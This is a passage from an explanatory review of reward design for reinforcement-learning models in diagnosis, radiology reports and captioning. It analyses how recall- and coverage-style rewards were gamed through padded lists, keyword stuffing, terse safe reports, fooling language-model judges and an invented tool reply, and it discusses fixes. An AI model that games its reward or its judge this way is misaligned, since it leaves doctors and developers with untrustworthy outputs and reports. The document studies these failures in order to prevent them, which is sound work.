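| *τ* = 0.8, then 1.5 | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The prompt sets a limit of ten diagnoses, so under the ordinary reward most lists were probably at or near that limit. These lists were the longest, but they did not contain the correct diagnosis more often than the lists averaging 7.39 entries. The shorter lists did better by 2.4 points, which could be chance because the margin of error is about 3 points either way. Hua and colleagues don't report how long the lists were before training, so it isn't clear whether the ordinary reward lengthened them or the other rewards shortened them.

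The formula scores a single answer highest, yet the models trained on it still gave more than seven answers. One plausible reason is that the prompt asks for a list. Another is that a separate bonus rewards tests that would distinguish between the candidates, which makes little sense with only one. Training also compares only responses that the model writes, so if it never gives a single diagnosis, there is no such response to reinforce. A trained model therefore may not learn the strategy that would score highest under the formula.

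The researchers also found a form of padding that a length penalty does little to prevent. The models learned to add rare diseases to their answers for every case, because a rare disease was correct in some training cases. They also gave vague diagnoses that could match many diseases. To fix this, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward if a diagnosis contradicted the patient's details or basic medical knowledge, or if it was too vague. The judge compares each diagnosis with related but incorrect diagnoses from the original case report, and considers it too vague if it also matches most of them.

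Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list of wrong diagnoses. A rare disease that fits the patient's age and sex may also pass the check for contradictions. Then only the length penalty applies, and at a *τ* of 0.8 it is close to zero for an entry at the bottom of a long list.

#### Lists of a fixed length

Fixing the length of the list prevents a model from raising its reward by adding more candidates. In *SkinFlow*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs by returning a ranked list with a set number of entries. Each position has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the first correct entry, which resembles reciprocal rank. The model can improve its reward only by choosing better candidates or ranking them better.

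The trained model's results are much stronger for lists than for single answers.

| Test set | Model | First entry correct | Correct diagnosis in first six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k (1,000 public images) | SkinFlow | 29.2% | 71.2% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (1,000 public images) | GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 42.9% |
| Developers' own set (about 200 images) | SkinFlow | 36.6% | 79.2% |
| Developers' own set (about 200 images) | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 68.8% |

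On the developers' own images, GPT-5.2 was slightly better than *SkinFlow* at naming the condition outright, but its six candidates missed it more often. Liu and colleagues argue that a reliable list of candidates makes doctors less likely to overlook a disease, which is a reasonable argument for rewarding lists. However, it is unclear whether the list reward produced *SkinFlow*'s advantage, because the experiments include no model trained to give a single answer, and the developers also changed how the model processes images.

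A fixed length has a drawback too, because the model has to fill every position even when the diagnosis is obvious. The reward doesn't depend on how sensible the other entries are, so a doctor who reads six possible diagnoses for a clear case of shingles may have to work out which five to ignore.

#### Spreading the list across several responses

The last design puts one answer in each response instead of a list. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which diagnoses a patient will receive at the next hospital visit. A patient usually receives several, such as heart failure, diabetes and pneumonia, and each counts as a correct answer. The model writes 16 responses for every patient, each naming one diagnosis.

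Zhang and colleagues divide the credit for a correct diagnosis by the number of responses that name it, so the total reward for the group is the number of different correct diagnoses it contains. If every correct response earned 1 instead, the model could give the same safe diagnosis 16 times without losing reward.

Suppose eight of 16 responses name heart failure, one names pneumonia, and seven are wrong. Each heart failure response earns 1/8, and the pneumonia response earns 1. The mean reward is also 1/8, so GRPO gives heart failure an advantage of zero and pneumonia an advantage of about 3.7. If a ninth response had named heart failure instead of a wrong diagnosis, the advantage for heart failure would have been negative, and training would have made a correct answer less likely.

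The division makes no difference when only one diagnosis is correct, because all the correct responses name the same disease and earn the same fraction, which GRPO's normalization cancels. A question like the one about the invented patient would be scored as it is under an ordinary reward, so this method neither encourages nor discourages guessing there.

The researchers compared the rewards on MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records. The last column shows recall for the model's 30 highest-ranked diagnoses. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of individual diagnoses, counting some more than others.

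| Training | Weighted F1 | Recall in top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.57 | 39.47 |
| Ordinary reward | 18.88 | 34.67 |
| Credit divided by frequency | 25.41 | 40.27 |
| Divided credit plus direct training on all correct diagnoses | 27.58 | 46.04 |

Under the ordinary reward, the average number of different correct diagnoses in a group of 16 responses fell from as high as 2.86 early in training to 1.52 by step 100. With divided credit, it was 2.89 at step 100. A reward that depends only on being right can make a model repeat one answer when several are needed, which is the opposite problem to over-listing.

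Measuring success by the top 30 diagnoses is lenient, however, because it doesn't penalize wrong entries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model used without further training, had a lower recall in its top 30 (42.57) but a higher weighted F1 (30.84). Which model looks better therefore depends on whether the measure penalizes wrong diagnoses.

### Ordering every test

Diagnoses aren't the only things a medical model can list too freely. Zhan and colleagues charge for extra diagnoses but also multiply the credit for a correct one by a factor that depends on how many of the available image reports the model obtained:

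factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × √(share of reports obtained)

A correct diagnosis keeps 10% of its credit if the model obtained none of the reports, 55% if it obtained a quarter of them, and all of it if it obtained every one. This is meant to stop the model from guessing without evidence. Obtaining reports earns nothing if the diagnosis is wrong, but the formula doesn't penalize unnecessary tests.

The trained model averaged 17.8 turns per patient on examinations, tests and consultations, up from 10.2 after supervised training and close to the limit of 20. The number of actions that revealed anything new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. GPT-5 also averaged 8.5 such actions, but in 12.8 turns. Some of the trained model's extra turns may have been necessary steps towards a report, and it saw 73% of the available findings, compared with 57%. Still, one would expect this pattern when another test can raise the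 reward but never lower it.

Medical examiners had the same problem with human candidates. Patient management problems, a written test format popular in the 1960s and 1970s, described a patient and offered a long menu of questions, tests and treatments. Candidates gained points for appropriate choices and could lose some for harmful ones. This scoring tended to favour thoroughness, so a candidate who selected many options could outscore an experienced doctor who chose only the few that mattered.

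Key-features tests, which examiners in Canada developed as a replacement, score only the decisions critical to the case. They also tell candidates how many options they may choose, and a candidate who exceeds the limit can get zero for the question. Unlike a small deduction for each extra choice, this penalty removes any benefit from selecting everything.

The limit has to be close to the number of choices the case needs. The pathology model of Hua and colleagues also had a limit, but that limit, ten diagnoses, was loose enough that the model averaged 9.56 when the reward did not penalize extra entries.

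## Earlier text scores that were gamed by naming the right things

By 2016, researchers had trained an image-captioning model on a score that compares graphs, and the model behaved like exam candidates who selected every option. Similar problems had already occurred with essay-scoring programs and web search engines, and have since occurred with X-ray reports.

### Image captions

SPICE, a score for image captions, is the closest precedent for a structural reward because it also matches a graph. A program turns a caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016, *SPICE*). The graph for "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" includes the object "girl", the attribute "young" and the relation "girl on top of court". The program does the same for captions that people wrote for the image, and the score is the F1 of the match. A relation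 counts only if all of its parts are right.

SPICE had a 0.88 correlation with human judgments across the 15 entries in a 2015 captioning competition and a set of human captions. CIDEr, which compares word sequences, reached 0.43. This comparison did not test what would happen if a model trained on the score. Anderson and colleagues warned that a system could "game" SPICE by producing objects, attributes and relations while ignoring grammar, but they left out a fluency check to keep the score simple.

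Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) then used SPICE as a reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. They first trained their model to imitate human captions. After reinforcement learning on SPICE alone, it wrote long, repetitive ones. Its caption for a photograph of a fire truck includes "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Three of the four examples in the paper break off mid-phrase, apparently because the researchers cut captions at 30 words.

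They blame the fact that SPICE ignores grammar, but that doesn't explain why longer captions scored well under F1, which should penalize padding. Two details of the score probably do. First, SPICE merges repeated mentions of an object, so a second "bus" doesn't lower the score, while each new preposition creates another relation that might match. Second, it merges the graphs of all the human captions for an image, at least five in this dataset, and one short caption can't cover everything in the merged graph.

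Suppose the merged graph has 20 items and a caption has five, four of them correct. Its precision is 80%, its recall 20% and its F1 0.32. If the model adds five more items and two of them are correct, precision falls to 60% but F1 rises to 0.40. As with lists of diagnoses, adding an item raises the expected F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which here is 16%.

Liu and colleagues give no figures for how bad the captions became, and they left the SPICE-only model out of their human evaluation. To fix the problem, they added SPICE and CIDEr in equal parts, a combination they call SPIDEr. On 492 images, human raters judged 38% of captions from the model without reinforcement learning to be at least okay. The SPIDEr-trained model did significantly better. It also beat a model trained on a mix of four word-matching scores by 4 percentage points, even though that model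 scored higher on all four.

They also say that a good score should give high marks to the captions people like, and that people should like any caption with a high mark. SPICE met only the first condition. Correlation with human ratings on ordinary captions mostly tests that condition, because ordinary captions include few of the strange ones that training on the score can produce.

Researchers still use graphs to score descriptions. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoSh* that SPICE doesn't track which object a detail belongs to. It keeps a single entry for "man" however many men a picture contains. In one of their examples, the man on the right of a painting pours water. SPICE gave a higher score to a description that said the central man was pouring it than to a better description of the painting.

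Their own score, PoSh, extracts a graph from each text and has a language model check whether each item appears in the other text, giving separate scores for mistakes and omissions. They used PoSh as a reward to train a model to describe artworks and compared the result with ordinary supervised training. Raters judged 40 pairs of descriptions on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the PoSh-trained model. That model scored +0.43 for omissions, −0.24 for mistakes and +0.14 overall. The sample is small, but the PoSh-trained model seems to have covered more and got more wrong, even though PoSh also measures mistakes.

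Two designs address the incentive to say more. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) trains a model to produce graphs of the objects in a video. It warns that rewarding recall alone can encourage the model to predict more relations, so it also rewards precision and F1 and penalizes unmatched objects and relations. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026) describes a model that captions changes between satellite images. Its graph reward compares a caption with each human caption separately and keeps the best score. This avoids the merged graph that rewarded long captions under SPICE.

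### X-ray reports

A radiology report lists what a doctor sees in an image, so matching entities is a natural way to score it. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, rewarded a model for naming the same medical entities as the doctor's report. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, extended the idea to relations. They used RadGraph, a set of 500 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, along with a model trained to mark new reports in the same way.

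RadGraph labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent, so "no pneumonia" doesn't match "pneumonia". The coverage rewards for reasoning traces lack this assertion label. Delbrouck and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, all of them F1 scores. The loosest matches entities and their labels. The middle version also checks whether each entity has any relation, and the strictest requires the right relation to the right entity.

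The middle version worked best. Reinforcement learning with it raised the model's F1 score on CheXbert, a separate program that checks reports for common findings such as an enlarged heart, from 44.8 to 62.2. The strictest version reached 51.4, so checking whole triples doesn't guarantee a better model. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the strictest version gave too little credit for relations that were partly right.

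They also warn that an entity reward used alone would encourage a model to abandon grammar and write things like "pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". To avoid this, they combined the RadGraph reward in equal parts with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, and kept a little ordinary training on human reports. The resulting reports named 20% more body parts than the doctors' own, but their median length was 7% lower, so the model wasn't simply padding.

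The reward also did not preserve the doctors' uncertainty, even though it penalized misplaced hedges. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered 3% of the observations that doctors had marked as uncertain. Afterwards it recovered none, and it stated 30% of them as definitely present or absent.

#### A model that wrote less

The clearest recent case of gaming a RadGraph reward went in the opposite direction from SPICE. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with GRPO on four different rewards. These included BERTScore and GLEU, which compare texts, and RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1 with BERTScore and other measures.

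| Reward | Average length (characters) | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 |

With RadGraph F1 as the reward, the reports shrank by more than half and CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. RadGraph F1 itself rose only 1.1 points, less than with any other reward. This may be partly because training used the strictest version of the score, while the table shows a looser one.

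The short reports probably consist of safe statements such as "no pneumothorax", which will often match because most X-rays show no collapsed lung. An unusual finding is much less likely to match when its location and relations also have to be right, and every miss lowers precision. There is also only one doctor's report to match, so there is less to gain from adding items than there was with SPICE. An average of CheXbert scores that weights rare and common findings equally fell from 30.5 to 18.4, which fits this explanation.

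#### Word salad on paper and in training

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) shows that RadGraph F1 can give nonsense a higher score than a sensible report. In its example, the reference report describes a normal chest. A sensible report with the same meaning scores 0.500, while one that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues in that style scores 0.750. The sensible report scores lower partly because it uses different words, such as "cardiac silhouette" where the reference has "heart size".

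The example from Guo and colleagues shows what the score allows, but their training run on RadGraph F1 doesn't seem to have produced word salad. BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences and would be close to zero for word salad, rose from 0.118 to 0.123. CheXpert F1, a measure similar to CheXbert's, rose slightly from 0.474 to 0.480. Training on BLEU-4 worked better, with a CheXpert F1 of 0.506 and a BLEU-4 of 0.143, so they chose BLEU-4 as their reward.

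Their method may have prevented the worst outcomes. Every three passes through the data, it returns the model to the version with the best validation score, which depends mainly on text measures. It also penalizes drift from a reference model about ten times as heavily as Gundersen and colleagues did. If the RadGraph run used these settings too, they would have pulled back a model that drifted into nonsense.

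#### A checklist for every patient

Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, used a cruder reward. It gives 30% of its weight to the share of terms from an anatomical checklist that appear in the report. The checklist is the same for every patient, so a model could earn this part in full without using the X-ray. Only the length term, with 5% of the weight, discourages padding.

Physicians who reviewed reports on 69 cases accepted 60.2% of the trained model's reports as complete, compared with 62.7% of the original model's. The share they judged free of invented findings also fell, from 68.8% to 65.1%. These differences are small, and supervised training came between the two versions, so the checklist may not have caused them. But rewarding the model for naming body parts evidently didn't produce reports that physicians found more complete.

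Developers now tend to use entity matching as one reward among several. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three RadGraph scores, from loose to strict, and adds three other rewards. Language-model judges have other problems. *CheXalign* (2024) used one such judge, GREEN, to choose which reports a model should learn to prefer, and for most training methods it found signs that higher GREEN scores came with longer reports. Choosing the training settings with a length-controlled version of the score led to much less added text.

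### Essays and short answers

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, called a quality that teachers care about a "trin" and a measurable feature that stands in for it a "prox". For example, a program might use the rarity of an essay's words as a prox for apt word choice.

The BABEL generator, built by the writing researcher Les Perelman and a group of students in 2014, takes a few keywords and produces an essay of grammatical, elaborate sentences that mean nothing. E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's scoring program, gave such essays high marks, and a later version still appeared to reward them. A human reader would notice at once that the essays are meaningless, which is a good reason to use scoring programs only alongside a human reader.

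Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, gave marks for keywords even without the fluent sentences that BABEL's essays needed. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) gives the scoring rule. On some questions, an answer got 100% if it contained at least one expected keyword and 0% otherwise. On others, the score was a percentage based on how many keywords the answer contained.

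The Independent reports that Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, found a way to beat it. Simmons's child had received 50 out of 100 on a first short-answer history assignment. After trial and error, they found that two full sentences followed by a list of every keyword that might apply earned 100% on every assignment. Simmons said the child had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

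Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that other students earned full marks by copying the question into the answer box, without having to think of keywords. More than 20,000 US schools were using Edgenuity, although short answers were only a small part of the work. Nobody seems to have counted how many students used these tricks.

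Copying the question closely resembles gaming the path reward of Kansal and Jha, under which a wrong diagnosis that repeats two of the patient's symptoms can earn as much as a correct diagnosis alone. In both cases, the question already contains some of the words that earn credit. Today a school could have a language model grade the answers instead of counting keywords. The model would catch a bare list of keywords, but the search agents of Zhao and colleagues learned to fool a language model judge with phrases that only sounded relevant.

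### Web search

Early web search engines ranked pages largely by how often they contained the words of a query. Website owners responded with keyword stuffing, repeating popular search terms and sometimes hiding them in white text on a white background. The number of links from other pages seemed harder to fake. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, models a surfer who usually follows a random link and sometimes jumps to a random page. A page ranks highly if the surfer visits it often.

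Spammers then built link farms, groups of pages that exist only to link to one another. Suppose 1,000 fake pages all link to one target page, which links back to each of them, and no other page links to the group. If the surfer follows links 85% of the time, the target's score is

(1 + 0.85 × 1,000) / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 460

times the average score on the web. The farm works because the surfer's random jumps land on fake pages as readily as on real ones, and the links then concentrate those visits on the target.

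TrustRank, which researchers from Stanford and Yahoo proposed in 2004, changes where the surfer jumps. People choose a small set of reputable pages, and the surfer jumps only to those. The farm's score then falls to zero, because no path leads to it from a trusted page. A spammer can get around this by persuading a reputable site to link to the farm, or by posting a link in that site's comments. TrustRank can also undervalue an honest page that no trusted page links to, even indirectly.

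The calculation is the same random walk with restart that Yan and colleagues use for diagnosis, except that it restarts from trusted pages instead of the patient's symptoms. Google still prohibits keyword stuffing and link schemes, and its ranking now uses many other signals, so neither trick works as simply as it once did.

### What carries over to structural rewards

Link farming mostly doesn't work against knowledge-graph rewards. A spammer can add pages and links to the web, but a model trained on a fixed knowledge graph can only choose which entities to name. The exception is a system that treats the model's own output as evidence, which may have happened when KG-R1 invented the graph server's replies.

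Keyword stuffing carries over, but probably in a more readable form. A spammer or student can see or guess the rule and write the easiest text that satisfies it. A model in training has no access to the rule, so training can strengthen a trick only after it appears by chance in the model's responses. A fluent model hardly ever writes "lungs lungs clear clear", but it often restates symptoms or lists possible diagnoses, and both can earn the same kind of credit. AffectGPT's synonyms and the hedging clauses in TikTok's search queries were also ordinary language before training made them excessive.

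Trial and error can still be effective because training allows so many attempts. Gundersen and colleagues' runs each scored about 1.2 million reports, far more attempts than any student could make at an Edgenuity question. Training can also pick up a small advantage that a person would never notice, such as a slightly better score for leaving out rare findings. However, a model stops learning from its reward when training ends, while a spammer keeps adapting as long as the site is online. Developers can therefore examine the model before anyone uses it.

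The usual fix in captioning and radiology is to compare the output with text that a person wrote, as CIDEr and BERTScore do to discourage word salad. This is harder with a knowledge graph, which supplies the names on the path to an answer but no example of a good argument to compare with the trace. Kansal and Jha used traces from a larger model as the reference, but they never tested that comparison separately. Structural rewards have one advantage over scores for captions and reports, because many of the questions have a single correct answer that a program can check.

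## Changing the reward so that naming more does not pay

When a program can check the final answer, the simplest fix is gating, which gives the structural reward only if that answer is correct. Other fixes match whole triples, penalize unnecessary or false statements, or score probabilities instead of names.

### Gating

Stephen and Jha gate the path reward of their neuroscience model:

total reward = answer term + path term − length penalty

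answer term = 1 if the final answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

path term = min((0.8 × coverage + 0.3 × *h*) × *φ*, 0.8) if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

As in Kansal and Jha's reward, *h* is the bonus for two matches and *φ* is the penalty for repetition. The length penalty starts at a set number of tokens and grows to 1 at the 1,792-token limit.

For the invented patient with pneumonia, a short trace without repetition earns the following.

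| Path entities in the trace | Total if the answer is rhinitis (wrong) | Total if the answer is pneumonia (right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cough | −1.0 | 1.27 |
| Cough and fever | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cough, fever and pneumonia | −1.0 | 1.8 |

The stuffed answer and the hedged enumeration both give rhinitis as the final answer, so they earn −1, compared with 0.5 under Kansal and Jha's additive reward. No wrong answer can now outscore a right one, because even a correct answer of the maximum length earns at least 0.

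Gating doesn't stop a model from padding the trace of a correct answer. A trace that lists all four diseases before picking pneumonia earns 1.8, as much as the reasoned answer. A trace that only repeats cough and fever also earns 1.8, because two of the three path entities are enough to reach the cap. Extra names don't lower the reward if the answer is wrong and may raise it if the answer is right, so training still favors adding them every time, whether or not the answer turns out to be right.

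This matters more as the model improves. Stephen and Jha's model wrote four responses to each training question, and before reinforcement learning it answered 87.3% of the test questions correctly. If it had that chance of being right on every training question, all four responses would be right about 58% of the time, and only the path term and the length penalty would determine their ranking. If three of the four correct responses name two path entities and the last names none, the last gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer among three right ones would get under an answer-only reward.

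Gating removes partial credit for near misses, so a group of four wrong answers again provides almost no signal. This is acceptable for Stephen and Jha because they first fine-tune the model on worked examples, after which most of its answers are right. The loss would be more serious on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

The results don't show what the gate contributed. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 89.5%, with the largest gain, 3.2 points, on five-hop questions. But the paper reports no run with an ungated path term or an answer-only reward. The printed training algorithm omits the gate, although the text emphasizes it. If the actual runs omitted it too, wrong answers would still have scored below right ones, because the weights would have limited the reward for a wrong answer to at most −0.2.

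### Matching whole triples

Stephen and Jha found that some of the model's wrong answers had traces that named the right entities but gave the wrong relation between them, such as describing a modulating connection as an inhibiting one. Their reward would not penalize the same mistake in the trace of a correct answer. A reward that checks whole triples should, in principle, catch it.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of RLKGF, try this in *Explore-on-Graph* with models that answer questions about Freebase and Wikidata. The prompt includes the relevant part of the graph. The main reward is the F1 score of the final answers. A second stage of training adds a path reward, which is the share of ground-truth triples that appear in the trace. A triple counts as present if its first entity, relation and second entity each occur somewhere in the trace.

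The three parts of a triple don't have to occur together or in the right order. In the invented example, the path has two triples, "pneumonia causes cough" and "pneumonia causes fever". The table shows how each trace would score under plain coverage, this triple check, and the Jaccard index. The Jaccard index is the number of shared entities divided by the number of distinct entities in the trace and the reference combined.

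| Reasoning trace | Coverage | Triple check | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keyword-stuffed answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keyword-stuffed answer plus the word "causes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shotgun list | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Hedged enumeration | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The triple check rejects the original list of keywords, but adding one word to the list satisfies it for both triples. "Fever causes pneumonia and cough" and "pneumonia causes neither cough nor fever" would also get full credit. The shotgun list and the hedged enumeration get no credit only because they use other verbs.

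Real relation names are harder to match by accident. In Freebase, the link between a baseball team and a title it won is named "sports.sports_team.championships", which no one would write in ordinary prose. But the model can copy it from the prompt. A trace that copied the entire graph would earn the full path reward, because the formula doesn't penalize irrelevant triples.

The trained model doesn't seem to have copied triples in bulk, which would have produced longer outputs and more irrelevant triples. On CWQ, the more complex question set, its outputs were about a quarter shorter than those of a model trained without the path reward (1,528 against 2,067 on average). It found 72.3% of the ground-truth triples, compared with 68.9% for the model trained on answers alone, and explored slightly fewer triples for each correct one. Its F1 score was also higher (73.9 against 70.8), though some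 of that gain may come from the second stage of training itself, if the other model did not have one.

A stricter method is to extract the triples from the trace and compare them as units. Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, do this for a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. One program finds the entities in the trace, and another links them by three relations: "located at", "suggestive of" and "modify". The reference is a chain of reasoning that GPT-4o wrote from the correct answer and the radiologist's report. The reward is

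total reward = answer term + 0.5 × entity match + 0.5 × triple match

where both matches are Jaccard indices. A bare list of keywords would earn nothing for triples, and irrelevant entities lower the entity match. But the reward isn't gated, so a wrong answer with a perfectly matching trace can earn as much as a correct answer whose trace matches nothing. The relations also have no label for absence, unlike RadGraph, so a denied finding could still match.

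Liang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the match, using 1,000 training questions for each. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the model's answer to be right and its reasoning fully correct.

| Reward | Correct answers | Precision of the trace | Recall of the trace | Right answer, correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 75.2% | 51.4% | 41.0% | 44.0% |
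| Answer only | 80.5% | 50.3% | 41.0% | 41.5% |
| Answer plus recall | 78.8% | 50.7% | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| Answer plus precision | 80.7% | 54.0% | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Answer plus F1 | 80.2% | 51.7% | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| Answer plus Jaccard | 82.8% | 52.2% | 42.1% | 48.7% |

Training on answers alone made the answers better and the reasoning slightly worse. Adding the Jaccard reward improved both. The Jaccard index *J* depends only on F1 (*J* = F1 / (2 − F1)), so for any one comparison the two rank traces identically, but the runs that used them differ by 2.6 points in accuracy. Much of that gap is probably chance, unless the different spacing of the scores matters a great deal. If it is chance, the 2.3-point lead over the answer-only run might be too.

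The recall reward is the closest of these to a coverage reward, and it didn't lead to padding. Traces from the recall run were shorter on average than those from the answer-only run. This is mildly reassuring, but the model made only one pass through the 1,000 questions, under a strong penalty for drifting from its starting point.

None of these experiments tests whether the model used the triples it wrote. A model could work out its answer in some other way and recite the triples because they earn reward. Yan and colleagues had a language model rate the traces for relevance and other qualities, and the path reward improved the ratings. But a recited triple looks just as relevant as one the model relied on.

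### Paying for precision as well as coverage

A coverage reward can also penalize everything else in the response. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops a reward of this kind, called FORK, for open-ended questions. Instead of a graph, it uses a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good response to a particular question should contain. The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of items that a response satisfies. This is recall, so it has the same weakness as path coverage.

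FORK scores a response in five steps.

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence each and drops greetings, headings and the like.
2. For each rubric item, a grader (another language model) marks the units that help to satisfy it. Each item has one point of credit, which those units share equally. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter of a point.
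3. The grader sets a threshold. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The grader also decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.
5. The reward combines precision *P* with rubric recall *R*:

reward = (1 + *β*²) × *P* × *R* / (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

With *β* = 1 this is F1, and a larger *β* gives more weight to recall. A three-sentence response that satisfies the whole rubric, with every sentence necessary and correct, gets a reward of 1. Adding seven unnecessary sentences lowers its precision to 0.3 and its F1 reward to 0.46, while a coverage reward would still be 1.

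Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 12,519 medical questions with several rewards. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then graded the responses and compared them with those of the untrained model. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length | Preferred on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | – |
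| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new items added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items on necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Coverage, with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
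| FORK without the credit system | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 | 63.4% |
| FORK (*β* = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

With the plain coverage reward, responses became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the untrained model. This is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding coverage can make a model pad its responses. Multiplying length by precision suggests that the useful content roughly doubled while the rest grew about fivefold. The limit was 2,000 tokens, so the lengths must be in characters, and many of these responses probably reached the limit.

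FORK kept most of the gain in recall and raised precision above that of the untrained model. With *β* = 1.25, recall was 35.8%, as high as with the coverage reward, at less than half the length. Precision was 49.0%. The model also satisfied 42.9% of the rubric items about what to leave out, up from 40.4% before training, whereas the coverage reward lowered this to 37.2%.

The results on science questions are similar but less pronounced. The coverage-trained model's responses beat the untrained model's 38.6% of the time, while FORK's did so 61.5% of the time. On ResearchQA, a separate set of science questions, the figures were 16.1% and 67.1%. FORK did reduce coverage somewhat, with recall on ResearchQA falling from 64.4% to 58.9%.

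Two rubric items that required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct did little to help. Perhaps one verdict on a whole response gives too little information. If a grader fails every long response for containing something unnecessary, removing half of the padding does not raise the reward. FORK judges each sentence, so deleting any useless sentence can raise the reward.

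The credit system also seems to identify useless sentences fairly well. Ryu and colleagues took 40 responses from the untrained model and deleted sentences, starting with those the system had marked unnecessary. Recall barely changed until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead chose which sentences to delete by asking the grader directly which were unnecessary, recall fell steadily from the start.

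The preference figures are less reliable than the differences in length and precision. Ryu and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with a different prompt for the judge. FORK still did well, at 84.8%, but a variant that used precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Preference figures that can change this much with the judge's prompt are a poor guide to which version of FORK is best. Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat the test for the coverage-trained models.

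FORK would leave a loophole if it were applied to reasoning traces, because its unit is the sentence. "Cough, fever and nasal congestion can come from pneumonia, rhinitis, asthma or enteritis" counts as one unit, though it names four diseases. A grader might well accept it as true, and it would earn credit from every rubric item it touches. A model could keep its precision high by packing many names into a few long sentences. This follows from the formula, but Ryu and colleagues report no such behaviour. Splitting traces into single claims would make this harder.

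FORK also relies on a language model as a judge, and Zhao and colleagues' search agents learned to fool one. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three much stronger models. The grader they chose correlated with that verdict at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity. Grading also takes a lot of computation, since the grader has to examine every sentence of 16 responses to each question.

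### Reducing recall for each false entry

A simpler penalty is possible when the output is a list that a program can read. Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to read malicious scripts and list the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files that they use. Security analysts search for these to find other infected machines. To prevent the model from earning recall by mass enumeration, the reward uses

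damped recall = recall / (1 + 0.65 × number of false entries)

When there is one correct entry to find, damped recall is 0.34 for a list with that entry and three false ones, and 0.13 with ten false ones. In these cases it is slightly stricter than F1, which would be 0.40 and 0.17. For the invented patient, using the beliefs from the earlier list calculations, damped recall averages 0.40 for rhinitis alone, 0.45 for rhinitis and pneumonia, and 0.34 for all four diseases. Adding pneumonia therefore still raises the average reward, but naming all four diseases lowers it.

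The penalty depends on the number of false entries rather than their share of the list. A model that finds all 20 addresses in a script and adds three false ones also keeps only 0.34 of its recall, although its F1 would be 0.93. This could discourage a model from attempting long lists even when most of its entries would be right.

Kim and colleagues combine damped recall with a precision term of equal weight. The precision term is negative if every entry is false, and the penalty is larger if the script contained nothing to find.

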